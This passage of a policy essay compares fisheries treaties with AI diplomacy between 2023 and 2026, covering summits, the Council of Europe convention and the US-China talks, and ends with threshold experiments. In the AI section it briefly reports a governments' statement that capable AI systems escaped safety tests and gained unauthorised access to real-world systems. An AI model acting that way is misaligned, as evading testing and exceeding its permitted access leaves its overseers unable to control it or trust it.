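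The talks that produced the zones began with the deep seabed. ITLOS's *The Tribunal*, a page by the court that hears disputes under the convention, traces them to a speech in November 1967, when Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, called for an international regime for the seabed. The conference opened in 1973. The next year, according to vLex's *The convention on law chronology*, it chose to treat the whole law of the sea as a "package deal", in which governments would settle nothing until they had settled everything. Coastal states wanted fish, naval powers wanted free passage through straits, and developing countries wanted a share of the minerals on the ocean floor. The United Nations explains in its legal history of the convention that the talks ran until 1982 because every government had to believe it would gain more than it lost from the package, even with the provisions it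 disliked.

Ratification then took longer than the talks. The convention needed sixty ratifications, and most industrialised countries held back because of the chapter on seabed mining, which would have obliged mining companies to share technology and capped their output. The sixtieth ratification came in November 1993, which meant the convention would enter into force a year later. In July 1994, before it did, governments adopted a second agreement that rewrote the mining chapter. The dispute over mining had delayed a treaty that also governed fishing, although nobody was yet mining the deep seabed commercially.

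The delay did less harm to fisheries than one might expect from the dates, because countries took the part of the package they wanted, the 200-mile zones, without waiting for the rest. Most of the conference accepted the zones by the mid-1970s, and the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and the European Community's members declared their own around 1977. The package deal probably still helped, because the naval powers might have resisted the zones without a promise of free passage.

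### Northern cod: one owner and a wrong estimate

Canada's new zone gave it control of most of the northern cod, a stock off Newfoundland and Labrador that fleets had fished since around 1500. A sole owner has reason to let a stock grow, and Canada tried to. Its policy was to take about a fifth of the catchable fish each year. This required knowing how many fish there were, and for most of the 1980s government scientists overestimated the number.

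The scientists used two indicators to estimate the size of the cod stock. Research ships trawled at randomly chosen positions every autumn, which gave an unbiased but erratic estimate. The commercial trawlers' catch per hour was steadier and looked more encouraging, but trawlers do not fish at random. As the cod declined, the survivors gathered in dense shoals, which captains targeted using sonar. Catch per hour therefore stayed high while the stock shrank. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, identify the reliance on commercial catch rates as a major reason the scientists overestimated the stock.

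Overestimates of a stock compound. If scientists believe there are 1,000,000 tonnes of catchable cod, a one-fifth rule gives a quota of 200,000 tonnes. If there are only 500,000 tonnes, the fleet takes two fifths. The next year the stock is smaller, but catch rates have held up, so the quota stays the same and the fleet takes an even larger share.

Inshore fishermen had complained since the mid-1980s that they were catching fewer and smaller cod, and officials tended to blame cold water. In early 1989 the scientists reworked their figures and found that the fleet had been taking about twice the intended share. The one-fifth policy would have required cutting the quota from 266,000 tonnes to about 125,000. The fisheries minister, worried about jobs, set it at 235,000. The government did not close the fishery until July 1992, when the stock was already collapsing. Grist's *The fishery that’s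 too big to fail* reports that the stock fell to less than 1 per cent of its former level and that more than 40,000 people lost their work.

The mistaken estimates explain the delay up to 1989, but for the next three and a half years ministers had the new, lower estimates and still cut catch limits too little. The earlier error may have made this easier, since opponents of the new figures could say that the scientists had been wrong before. Free riding explains little of the delay. Foreign trawlers fished just outside the zone, but Canada's own boats took most of the catch, and Canada could stop them without any other government's consent. Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, compared with a peak catch of about 800,000 in 1968.

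### Fish that cross the boundary

The 200-mile zones pushed foreign fleets to the high seas without reducing their number. Many stocks straddle the boundary. *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium* (Calderwood and Ulmer, 2023) describes how a country that managed its own waters well produced more fish for foreign boats waiting just outside, which bore none of the cost. The Law of the Sea Convention told states to seek agreement on such stocks but set no rules for them. In 1995 Canadian patrol boats fired on a Spanish trawler just beyond Canada's zone, then arrested its captain and towed it into port.

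Talks on a UN Fish Stocks Agreement were already under way, and governments adopted the text that August. It requires countries that fish a straddling stock to join the regional body that manages it or follow that body's rules. It also allows inspectors from one party to board another party's vessels on the high seas.

Ratification was the slow stage again. The agreement needed only thirty ratifications, but getting them took more than six years. One reason was that the European Community's members had decided to ratify together, which they did only in December 2003. Several countries whose fleets fish far from home disliked the boarding rules. Japan joined in 2006 and South Korea in 2008. The agreement therefore entered into force without many of the fleets it was meant to restrain.

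### Twenty years on fishing subsidies

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), the negotiations caused most of the delay. Trade ministers took up fishing subsidies in Doha in 2001 as one item in a broad round of talks. Governments were supposed to accept all parts of the round together, so the talks on fishing stalled along with those on farm trade. In 2015 UN members set a goal of banning the worst subsidies by 2020, but the WTO missed that date. South Centre's *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025), from a think tank of developing countries, says ministers were by then under heavy pressure to show that the WTO could still agree on anything. In June 2022 they split the subject in two and adopted an agreement on the easier part.

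The 2022 agreement bans subsidies for illegal and unreported fishing, for fishing overfished stocks unless measures are in place to rebuild them, and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. Developing countries have two years' grace from the first two bans within their own zones. Governments may still subsidize fuel, as in the example above, as well as new boats and running costs, which lets fleets keep fishing when they would otherwise lose money. Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026) puts all fishing subsidies at about $35 billion a year, of which researchers class more than $22 billion as harmful. WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies* describes the UN goal as fully met, but the goal's wording covers subsidies that contribute to overcapacity and overfishing, so South Centre is right to call the result partial.

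Exemptions for poorer countries have been the main difficulty in the second half. Drafts from 2024 would let a government keep its subsidies if it could show that its fish stocks were healthy. Rich countries have the survey ships and scientists to show this, but many developing countries do not, so India argues that the test would protect the biggest spenders. In 2024 it proposed judging countries by subsidy per fisher instead, and compared its own $35 a year with up to $79,000 in some developed countries. That measure favors countries with many fishers, since the effect on a fish stock depends on the total subsidy, not the amount per fisher. But it shows why a uniform rule looks unfair to India. The Week's *WTO's fisheries pact* (2026) reports that India wants a 25-year transition for developing countries and a permanent exemption for small-scale fishers.

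Negotiators have also disagreed about whether stricter rules for distant-water fleets should start at 2 or 4 per cent of the world's catch, and whether to exempt developing countries that catch less than 0.8 per cent. Side payments might settle some of these disputes, but by June 2025 governments had pledged only 11.5 million Swiss francs to the WTO's fisheries fund, a tiny fraction of what the ozone treaty's fund has received.

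Pew Charitable Trusts' *3 core elements could help improve historic fishing deal* (2026) reports that members came close to consensus in Abu Dhabi in February 2024. Kristen Hopewell, a trade policy specialist quoted by Mongabay, says only three of the 166 members are now blocking agreement: India, Indonesia and the United States. Indonesia says the draft infringes its rights within its own zone. The United States rejected the draft in September 2025 without publicly explaining why. If consensus fails, existing subsidies continue, so a government that wants to keep paying them loses nothing by refusing.

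The 2022 agreement contains a clause meant to change that. If members do not adopt comprehensive rules by September 2029, four years after it entered into force, the agreement lapses unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise. The clause puts pressure on governments that value the existing bans, but little on India and Indonesia. Those two had not accepted the agreement, though 119 members had by late March 2026, according to eTrade for all's *Ministers exchange views on key WTO topics, consider paths forward at MC14*.

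That month, ministers meeting in Yaoundé asked for recommendations by their next conference in 2028. Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) predicts that full talks will restart in 2027 and that distant-water fleets will probably be a point of dispute. On 30 November, the WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, warned that progress in all the organisation's negotiations was too slow (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026).

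### The Donut Hole: agreement after the collapse

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union restricted foreign trawlers in their Bering Sea zones. The trawlers moved to the Donut Hole, an area of high seas enclosed by the two zones, and found a large stock of pollock there.

| Year | Reported catch (tonnes) | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 363,400 | |
| 1988 | 1,395,900 | American fisheries managers call for a moratorium |
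| 1989 | 1,447,600 | |
| 1991 | 293,400 | Six-country talks begin |
| 1992 | 10,000 | The six agree to stop fishing in 1993 and 1994 |
| 1994 | 0 | Governments sign the convention |

The 1988 call failed partly because catches were still excellent and international experts thought the stock was large. Calderwood and Ulmer point out that it also looked self-serving, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had closed its own pollock fishery. By 1992 the catch had fallen by more than 99 per cent from its peak. The United States stopped fishing the same stock in its own waters and passed a law penalising foreign vessels that fished in the Donut Hole. That August, China, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Russia and the United States agreed on the two-year moratorium. They had a permanent treaty ready eighteen months later, after ten conferences in three years.

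Dunlap (1994), in *A Pollock-Fishing Agreement for the Central Bering Sea*, explains how the treaty copes with the consensus rule. The parties set each year's total catch by consensus, but if they cannot agree, a formula decides:

| Estimated pollock in the Aleutian Basin (million tonnes) | Allowed catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Under 1.67 | 0 |
| 1.67 to under 2.0 | 130,000 |
| 2.0 to under 2.5 | 190,000 |
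| 2.5 or more | Back to the parties |

The estimate also has a fallback formula. If the American and Russian institutes lack the data to agree on an estimate, the parties take the American survey of a spawning area near the Aleutian Islands and assume that the area holds 60 per cent of the total. In 2007 this method gave about 487,000 tonnes for the whole basin. AFSC, the American research centre for Alaskan fisheries, reported that this was 29 per cent of the level needed to allow any fishing. A government therefore cannot get more fish by blocking a decision, whereas at the WTO it can keep its subsidies that way.

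The convention also required satellite transmitters on every vessel and let parties board and inspect each other's boats and put observers on them. They have had little chance to use these powers because the stock has stayed below the level required for fishing since the convention took effect, according to NOAA Fisheries' *The Convention on the Conservation and Management of the Pollock Resources*. In *An Empty Donut Hole* (2011), the fisheries biologist Bailey calls the stock's collapse the most spectacular in North American history. He mainly blames overfishing, and says scientists still did not know how the Donut Hole fish were related to neighbouring stocks.

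Slow recovery is common. *Marine Fish Population Collapses* (Hutchings and Reynolds, 2004) examined more than 230 fish populations and found that most showed little or no change up to fifteen years after a collapse. Fisheries may have a danger threshold that governments cannot see until they have crossed it. The pollock treaty took only three years to negotiate, but it still came too late to save the stock.

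### The Arctic: agreement before the first catch

The high seas around the North Pole cover about 2.8 million square kilometres, slightly more than the Mediterranean. Ice had always kept fishing boats out. As it melted, Alaskan officials and fishing companies who remembered the Donut Hole worried that the same thing would happen further north. In June 2008 President George W. Bush signed a congressional resolution calling for an international agreement. In 2009 the United States closed its own Arctic waters to commercial fishing, so unlike in 1988, it was asking other countries to do what it had already done.

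The first seven years were still slow. Russia doubted that fish would ever move north in commercial numbers, and Russia, Norway and Iceland feared that the talks would cause disputes about how far their waters extended. The five countries with Arctic coasts held formal talks from 2010, while scientists met between rounds, and by 2014 they had settled for a non-binding declaration. Russia's invasion of Crimea that year delayed the signing until July 2015.

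China, Japan, South Korea, Iceland and the European Union then joined the talks, because their fleets had the right to fish on the high seas. The ten parties met six times in two years and finished in November 2017. The Asian governments also took part because the treaty would make them equal members, whereas they were only observers at the Arctic Council, the region's main forum.

The agreement bans commercial fishing for sixteen years and sets up joint research into whether any fishing there could be sustainable. David Balton, the American who chaired the talks, recounts in *The Arctic Fisheries Agreement Enters into Force* that the coastal states wanted a longer ban and the fishing powers a shorter one. After sixteen years, the ban renews every five years unless a party objects. All ten parties had to ratify the agreement before it could enter into force, so any of them could have blocked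 it. China ratified last, in May 2021, after a delay that Calderwood and Ulmer attribute to the pandemic.

This was the first treaty among many countries to close an area of sea before commercial fishing had begun there. Japan's foreign ministry said in a summary of the agreement (2025) that nobody was fishing the area commercially. Supporters call the treaty a model of the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a possible harm is a reason to hold back until more is known. Scientific ignorance usually favours those who want to carry on, but here nobody knew what fish there were, and governments treated that as a reason to wait. Relations between the parties were bad for much of the period, with disputes over Syria, Crimea and interference in the 2016 American election, and later a trade war between the United States and China. Balton says these conflicts threatened the agreement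 many times but did not stop it.

The ban has not been seriously tested yet. Russia has been preparing to open a pollock fishery in its own waters north of the Bering Strait. If large stocks reach the central Arctic, the ban will require its members to give up fish they could otherwise catch for the first time.

### Small numbers, crisis and the absence of an industry

Six governments negotiated the pollock treaty and ten negotiated the Arctic one, compared with 166 members at the WTO. Having fewer parties should make talks quicker, as the trade data in the first section also suggest, but a dispute in the Barents Sea shows that it is not enough to guarantee a quick agreement. In the early 1990s Icelandic trawlers began catching cod in the Loophole, a pocket of high seas between the Norwegian and Russian zones. Only three countries had to agree, but fishing supplied much of Iceland's export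 income. Norway barred vessels that had fished in the Loophole from its own waters, Russia later did the same, and companies in both countries boycotted them, but Iceland kept fishing. The three countries reached an agreement only in 1999, after catches in the Loophole had fallen steeply.

The Loophole and the Donut Hole both suggest that a crisis speeds up agreement. One explanation is that a collapse frightens governments into acting. Another is that it leaves them little to give up. When the six countries stopped fishing in the Donut Hole, they gave up an annual catch of about 10,000 tonnes, down from 1.4 million. Calderwood and Ulmer cite a study of the Loophole which found that declining catches had narrowed the gap between what Iceland demanded and what its neighbours offered. American penalties took effect in the Donut Hole in the same year as the moratorium, so they may also have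 helped. But Norway's sanctions on Iceland achieved little while the fishing was good.

The Arctic treaty required governments to give up little for the opposite reason. No fleet had begun to depend on the area, so limits there put no company's boats or port's jobs at risk. Calderwood and Ulmer conclude that limits are much easier to impose before a fishery exists, and this is probably the most important of the three factors. But the absence of an industry helps most when nobody is confident of large profits. Seabed mining had no established industry either, yet governments fought over its future profits for two decades because many people in the 1970s expected them to be enormous. Few people expected to find a great deal of fish near the North Pole.

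Having few parties therefore seems to matter mainly when the stakes are already low. Because there were few of them, the Arctic parties could insist on unanimous ratification without waiting twelve years for it, and the pollock parties could design a formula around one stock.

### Finding the boats

The parties to a fishing ban can enforce it only as well as they can find the boats. Larger vessels carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position, mainly to prevent collisions, and anyone can follow the signals. But many countries do not require fishing boats to use one, and crews can switch it off.

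Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, looked for the missing vessels in radar images from 2017 to 2021. Radar shows metal ships at night and through cloud. A machine-learning model identified the vessels and estimated which were fishing, and the researchers compared all the vessels' positions with the public signals. About three quarters of the industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, compared with roughly a quarter of transport and energy vessels. Many of the untracked fishing boats were off Africa and southern Asia. Maps based on public signals had therefore made European waters look far busier, relative to the rest of the world, than they were.

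An untracked vessel may still be legal, as it may report privately to its own government. The images also covered mostly coastal waters and missed most boats under about 15 metres long. Even so, outsiders can now count undeclared ships, which was impossible when Soviet whalers were falsifying their catches.

Later research used the same kind of images to check protected areas. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing in coastal marine protected areas* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) found industrial fishing vessels in 47 per cent of the coastal reserves studied, and about two thirds of the vessels were untracked. Many reserves permit such fishing, however. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025) covered only strictly protected reserves and found about one fishing vessel per 20,000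 square kilometres, roughly a ninth of the density in unprotected waters. Clear bans seem to keep most industrial boats out, although governments may also have chosen to protect places that few boats would have fished anyway.

Satellites can help enforce a closed area such as the central Arctic. They are less useful for the WTO agreement, because a picture of a trawler does not show who paid for its fuel. Members instead depend on governments to report their own subsidies. Members reviewed the first 34 notifications on 29 October 2026, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026).

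## Frontier AI diplomacy from 2023 to 2026

Governments held their first summit on the dangers of frontier AI in November 2023. By December 2026 they had held three more and adopted one treaty, and the presidents of the United States and China had discussed the subject in person. But no international agreement limits how capable a model may be or requires developers to test models before release, and formal talks on such an agreement have not begun. AI is therefore still in the first of the five stages that environmental treaties go through, the period between the warning and the start of talks.

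### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate in studying the risks, but they took on no binding obligations. The nearest climate counterpart is the Geneva conference of 1979, although experts, rather than governments, dominated that meeting.

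At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, made voluntary promises. Each would publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies choose their own thresholds, much as countries choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement. The Seoul promises are weaker, though, because the Paris Agreement at least legally requires countries to submit a target. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also agreed to work on shared thresholds, but China did not sign their statement.

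The French government called the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and gave more attention to investment and public benefit. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the meeting that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while British officials said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and neglected national security. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. More than eighty countries, this time including the United States, endorsed its voluntary declaration.

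The number of signatures roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but this is weak evidence of progress towards limits, because the later texts dealt less with danger.

### The one treaty

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, has produced the only treaty devoted to AI. Its negotiating committee first met in April 2022, and ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. The talks took about two years, compared with just over three for the Vienna Convention on ozone. Countries outside Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the drafting. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the convention the day it opened for signature in September 2024. China was not involved. The convention enters into force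 after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

States that ratify the convention must make sure their public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to complain about harm, and consider whether to ban some uses or place a moratorium on them. For other private companies, a state may either apply the same obligations or address the risks through other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and largely excludes research on systems that are not yet in use.

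The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is well ahead of any other AI agreement in legal form, but it addresses a different problem from frontier AI development. A government might be in breach if one of its courts relied on a biased algorithm, but probably not if a company trained a dangerous model and kept it in the laboratory. The Vienna Convention also set no limits, but it dealt with the same chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricted two and a half years later. A protocol on frontier AI would fit awkwardly under the AI convention, which omits defence and most research. The convention is therefore better evidence that many governments can quickly agree on a text about AI than that they are close to limiting its development.

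### New institutions and a call for mandatory testing

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. He said it would help stop a few countries and companies from keeping AI to themselves. The proposal emphasised sharing the technology with developing countries and set no cap on what models may do. An agreement on the Chinese-led body followed in July 2026. Such an organisation mainly commits its members to an institution, like the part of a framework convention that creates meetings and a secretariat. China has good reason to want a body in which it sets the agenda, and the promise of equal membership had already helped to bring it into the Arctic fisheries treaty.

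A group of mostly smaller and middle-sized countries made more specific demands on 22 September 2026. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in a statement that the Dutch government published, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Norway and Finland led the effort, and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore were among those who signed. They said that capable AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They made three requests:

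1. Companies should adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional bodies should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region should have access to the expertise needed to evaluate models.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and consider a new one to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

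The third request comes closest to a proposal for a treaty body, but the leaders asked only that governments consider it. The statement is not binding, even on its signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc notes. Nearly all the companies whose models would need testing are based in those countries.

The statement resembles Norway's ozone meeting of 1980, but the ozone campaign soon had the support of the United States, the largest producer of CFCs, and the AI group has no comparable member. Its strongest source of influence is probably the European market, where the European Union's AI Act already requires companies selling the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, wherever the companies are based. However, Europe is not fully united, since the Commission and Germany signed the September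 statement but France did not.

The day after the statement, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks. On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the possibility of a treaty in the General Assembly, without formally proposing one. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he asked governments to "explore all options", including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He also suggested an institution that could set common technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecommunications and the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear technology. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made a similar call for a common legal framework.

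Balakrishnan wanted rigorous testing before models are deployed, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He thought it was too late for a pause, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He also said that a lasting arrangement must give every state a stake, including those without advanced models. Developing countries made much the same demand in the climate talks, where it led to long disputes over money and who should act first.

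Small states have started large treaties this way before. Malta's 1967 speech on the seabed led to the Law of the Sea conference, though the conference did not open until six years later. Singapore's suggestion is where Malta's was in 1967, with no negotiating committee and no date set.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The second Trump administration opposed international rules more strongly. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

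Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). The visit followed a month of unusual warnings from the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company was slowing down too.

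Trump nonetheless said on the first full day of talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, in remarks quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's public remarks do not fit Trump's description very well. He said that AI should always be under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts his call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. But a general appeal for human control commits a government to little, and Xi did not offer to limit Chinese models.

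The United States and China agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the American and Chinese versions together, and they are almost identical except for the name of the technology. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said that both sides had agreed to use it, but Beijing's text still calls them the AI Dialogue.

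The agreement set no common tests and did not restrict the training or release of any model. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

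Governments can set up firmer alert systems than this, and quickly. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months, and it entered into force a month later. It defines which accidents states must report and what information they must give. Notification is easier to agree on than limits because governments give up secrecy about an accident but can continue the activity that caused it. Every government in Europe had also just seen from Chernobyl how much harm could come from keeping an accident secret.

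The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In the same report, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing argued that crisis mechanisms and regular contact between officials could make relations more durable than personal diplomacy between the two leaders could. His hope is reasonable, but China suspended its climate talks with the United States in 2022, and either government could drop the AI dialogue as easily.

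### What November added

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him warning against illusions about the two countries' differences. Six days later the US government announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

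Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

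Bessent described a second understanding on television the next day. He said both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports his view that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

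The military understanding goes further than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither it nor the guardrails came with published definitions or a way to check compliance, and Bessent's reference to "major" operations leaves it unclear whether smaller ones are covered. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop a company from building a more dangerous model. The reported results did not include the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected.

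The best environmental comparison is the joint announcement by Obama and Xi in November 2014. That was not binding either, but it contained dated targets, so other governments could later check whether they were met. The Shenzhen understandings contain no such targets. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI.

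The G20 is a sensible forum because all six powers missing from the September statement belong to it, and its twenty or so members are far easier to bring together than the whole United Nations. Britain can also deal with both camps. It signed the Bletchley declaration, sided with the United States in Paris, and stayed out of the September statement in the same week that Burnham said he wanted to broker a global agreement.

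Working through the G20 may produce a weaker text, because the group operates by consensus and its declarations are not treaties. The Compact as described would set out the aims of a framework convention without the legal obligations, which might be all the United States would accept. Human oversight is the easiest of the four subjects to agree on, since both Trump and Xi have already endorsed it in some form. Independent checks would be much harder, judging by the American and Chinese quarrel over them at Copenhagen.

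### How the steps compare

| Step | Taking part | Binding? | Nearest environmental counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | Geneva climate conference, 1979 |
| Seoul company promises, May 2024 | 16 companies | No | Self-chosen targets under the Paris Agreement |
| Council of Europe convention, May 2024 | European states, the EU and several others, without China | Yes, for states that ratify, but with no limits on capability | Vienna Convention, in form only |
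| World AI organisation, July 2026 | China and other founding members | On membership, not on models | The institutions of a framework convention |
| Call for mandatory testing, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | No | Norway's ozone meeting, 1980 |
| Framework convention idea, September 2026 | Singapore, with a similar call from Turkey | No | Malta's seabed speech, 1967 |
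| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The US and China | No | The Obama–Xi announcement of 2014, without targets |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | G20 members, if they agree | Not as described | The aims of a framework convention, without a treaty |

Only the Council of Europe's convention has completed the second stage, from talks to an adopted text. The other steps either prepare for talks or are not part of the treaty process.

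### Fast progress or none?

There is a good case that AI diplomacy has moved quickly. In 1982, three years after the Geneva conference, governments were still far from negotiating on climate. They set up the IPCC in 1988, nine years after Geneva, whereas the first full international scientific report on AI safety came out fifteen months after Bletchley. American and Chinese presidents first announced climate targets together 35 years after Geneva, but they were discussing AI within about a year of Bletchley. Twenty-one governments have also asked for mandatory tests and a body that could verify compliance, neither of which was in the Bletchley Declaration.

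Some of this speed comes from reusing what climate diplomats had to work out for themselves, such as how governments could commission a scientific assessment or divide a problem between a convention and its protocols. This saves AI diplomats time in setting up talks, but it helps less with deciding who should give up what, which took much longer in the climate case.

The comparison also depends on the starting date. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Counting from then, AI diplomacy has spent about three and a half years in a stage that took seven and a half for ozone. But the mathematician I. J. Good warned in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that humans would need to keep it under control. Counting from Good's article, AI diplomacy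 has been slower than diplomacy on either ozone or climate. The later date makes AI diplomacy look faster, but it also seems fairer, because there was no such technology to regulate in 1965.

None of these steps limits anything. The climate convention of 1992 contained no binding limits either, and the difficult negotiations came afterwards. In AI diplomacy, too, the texts with the widest support require the least. The United States and China both signed the general declaration at Bletchley, but neither joined the specific demands of September 2026. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Other analysts in the same article thought modest steps could still lead to closer cooperation as more people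 use the technology.

The sceptics have the better argument about limits. The United States, which has the strongest models, openly opposes global rules, and other governments' activity cannot make up for that. Still, in eight weeks Trump went from wanting to leave AI alone to endorsing minimum guardrails, so the American position may be less fixed than his speeches suggest.

A negotiating mandate with a deadline would be better evidence of progress than another declaration. Governments adopted the Montreal and Kyoto protocols less than three years after agreeing on such mandates. They have not agreed on one for frontier AI, and at the G20 any member, including the United States, could block one.

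## Scientific uncertainty: what experiments show and how it applies to AI

Firmer science did little to speed up the climate talks once they had begun, and governments limited CFCs in 1987 before scientists could explain the ozone hole. But some kinds of uncertainty can hinder cooperation. Governments can be uncertain about whether any harm will occur, how bad it will be, or where the danger threshold lies. In laboratory games, people cooperate well when they do not know exactly how bad the harm will be, but badly when they do not know where the threshold is.

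### The threshold experiments

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student received €11 and could buy up to twenty poker chips for the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each, much as a country's first cuts in pollution are cheaper than its later ones. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. But if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. (Each student also had €20 in reserve, so that nobody could end up owing money.)

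Before buying chips, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged how many they would buy themselves, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each of four versions. Where a value was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel picked it after everyone had bought their chips, and every value in the range was equally likely.

| Version | Threshold (chips) | Loss per student | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
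|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of loss uncertain | 150 | €10–20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 100–200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 100–200 | €10–20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. With an uncertain threshold, sixteen of the twenty groups bought so few chips that they were certain to lose, and the other four had at most a 20 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. The groups with an uncertain threshold had proposed a higher average target, about 166 chips compared with about 150 where the threshold was known, but then bought half as many.

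### Why an unknown threshold destroys cooperation

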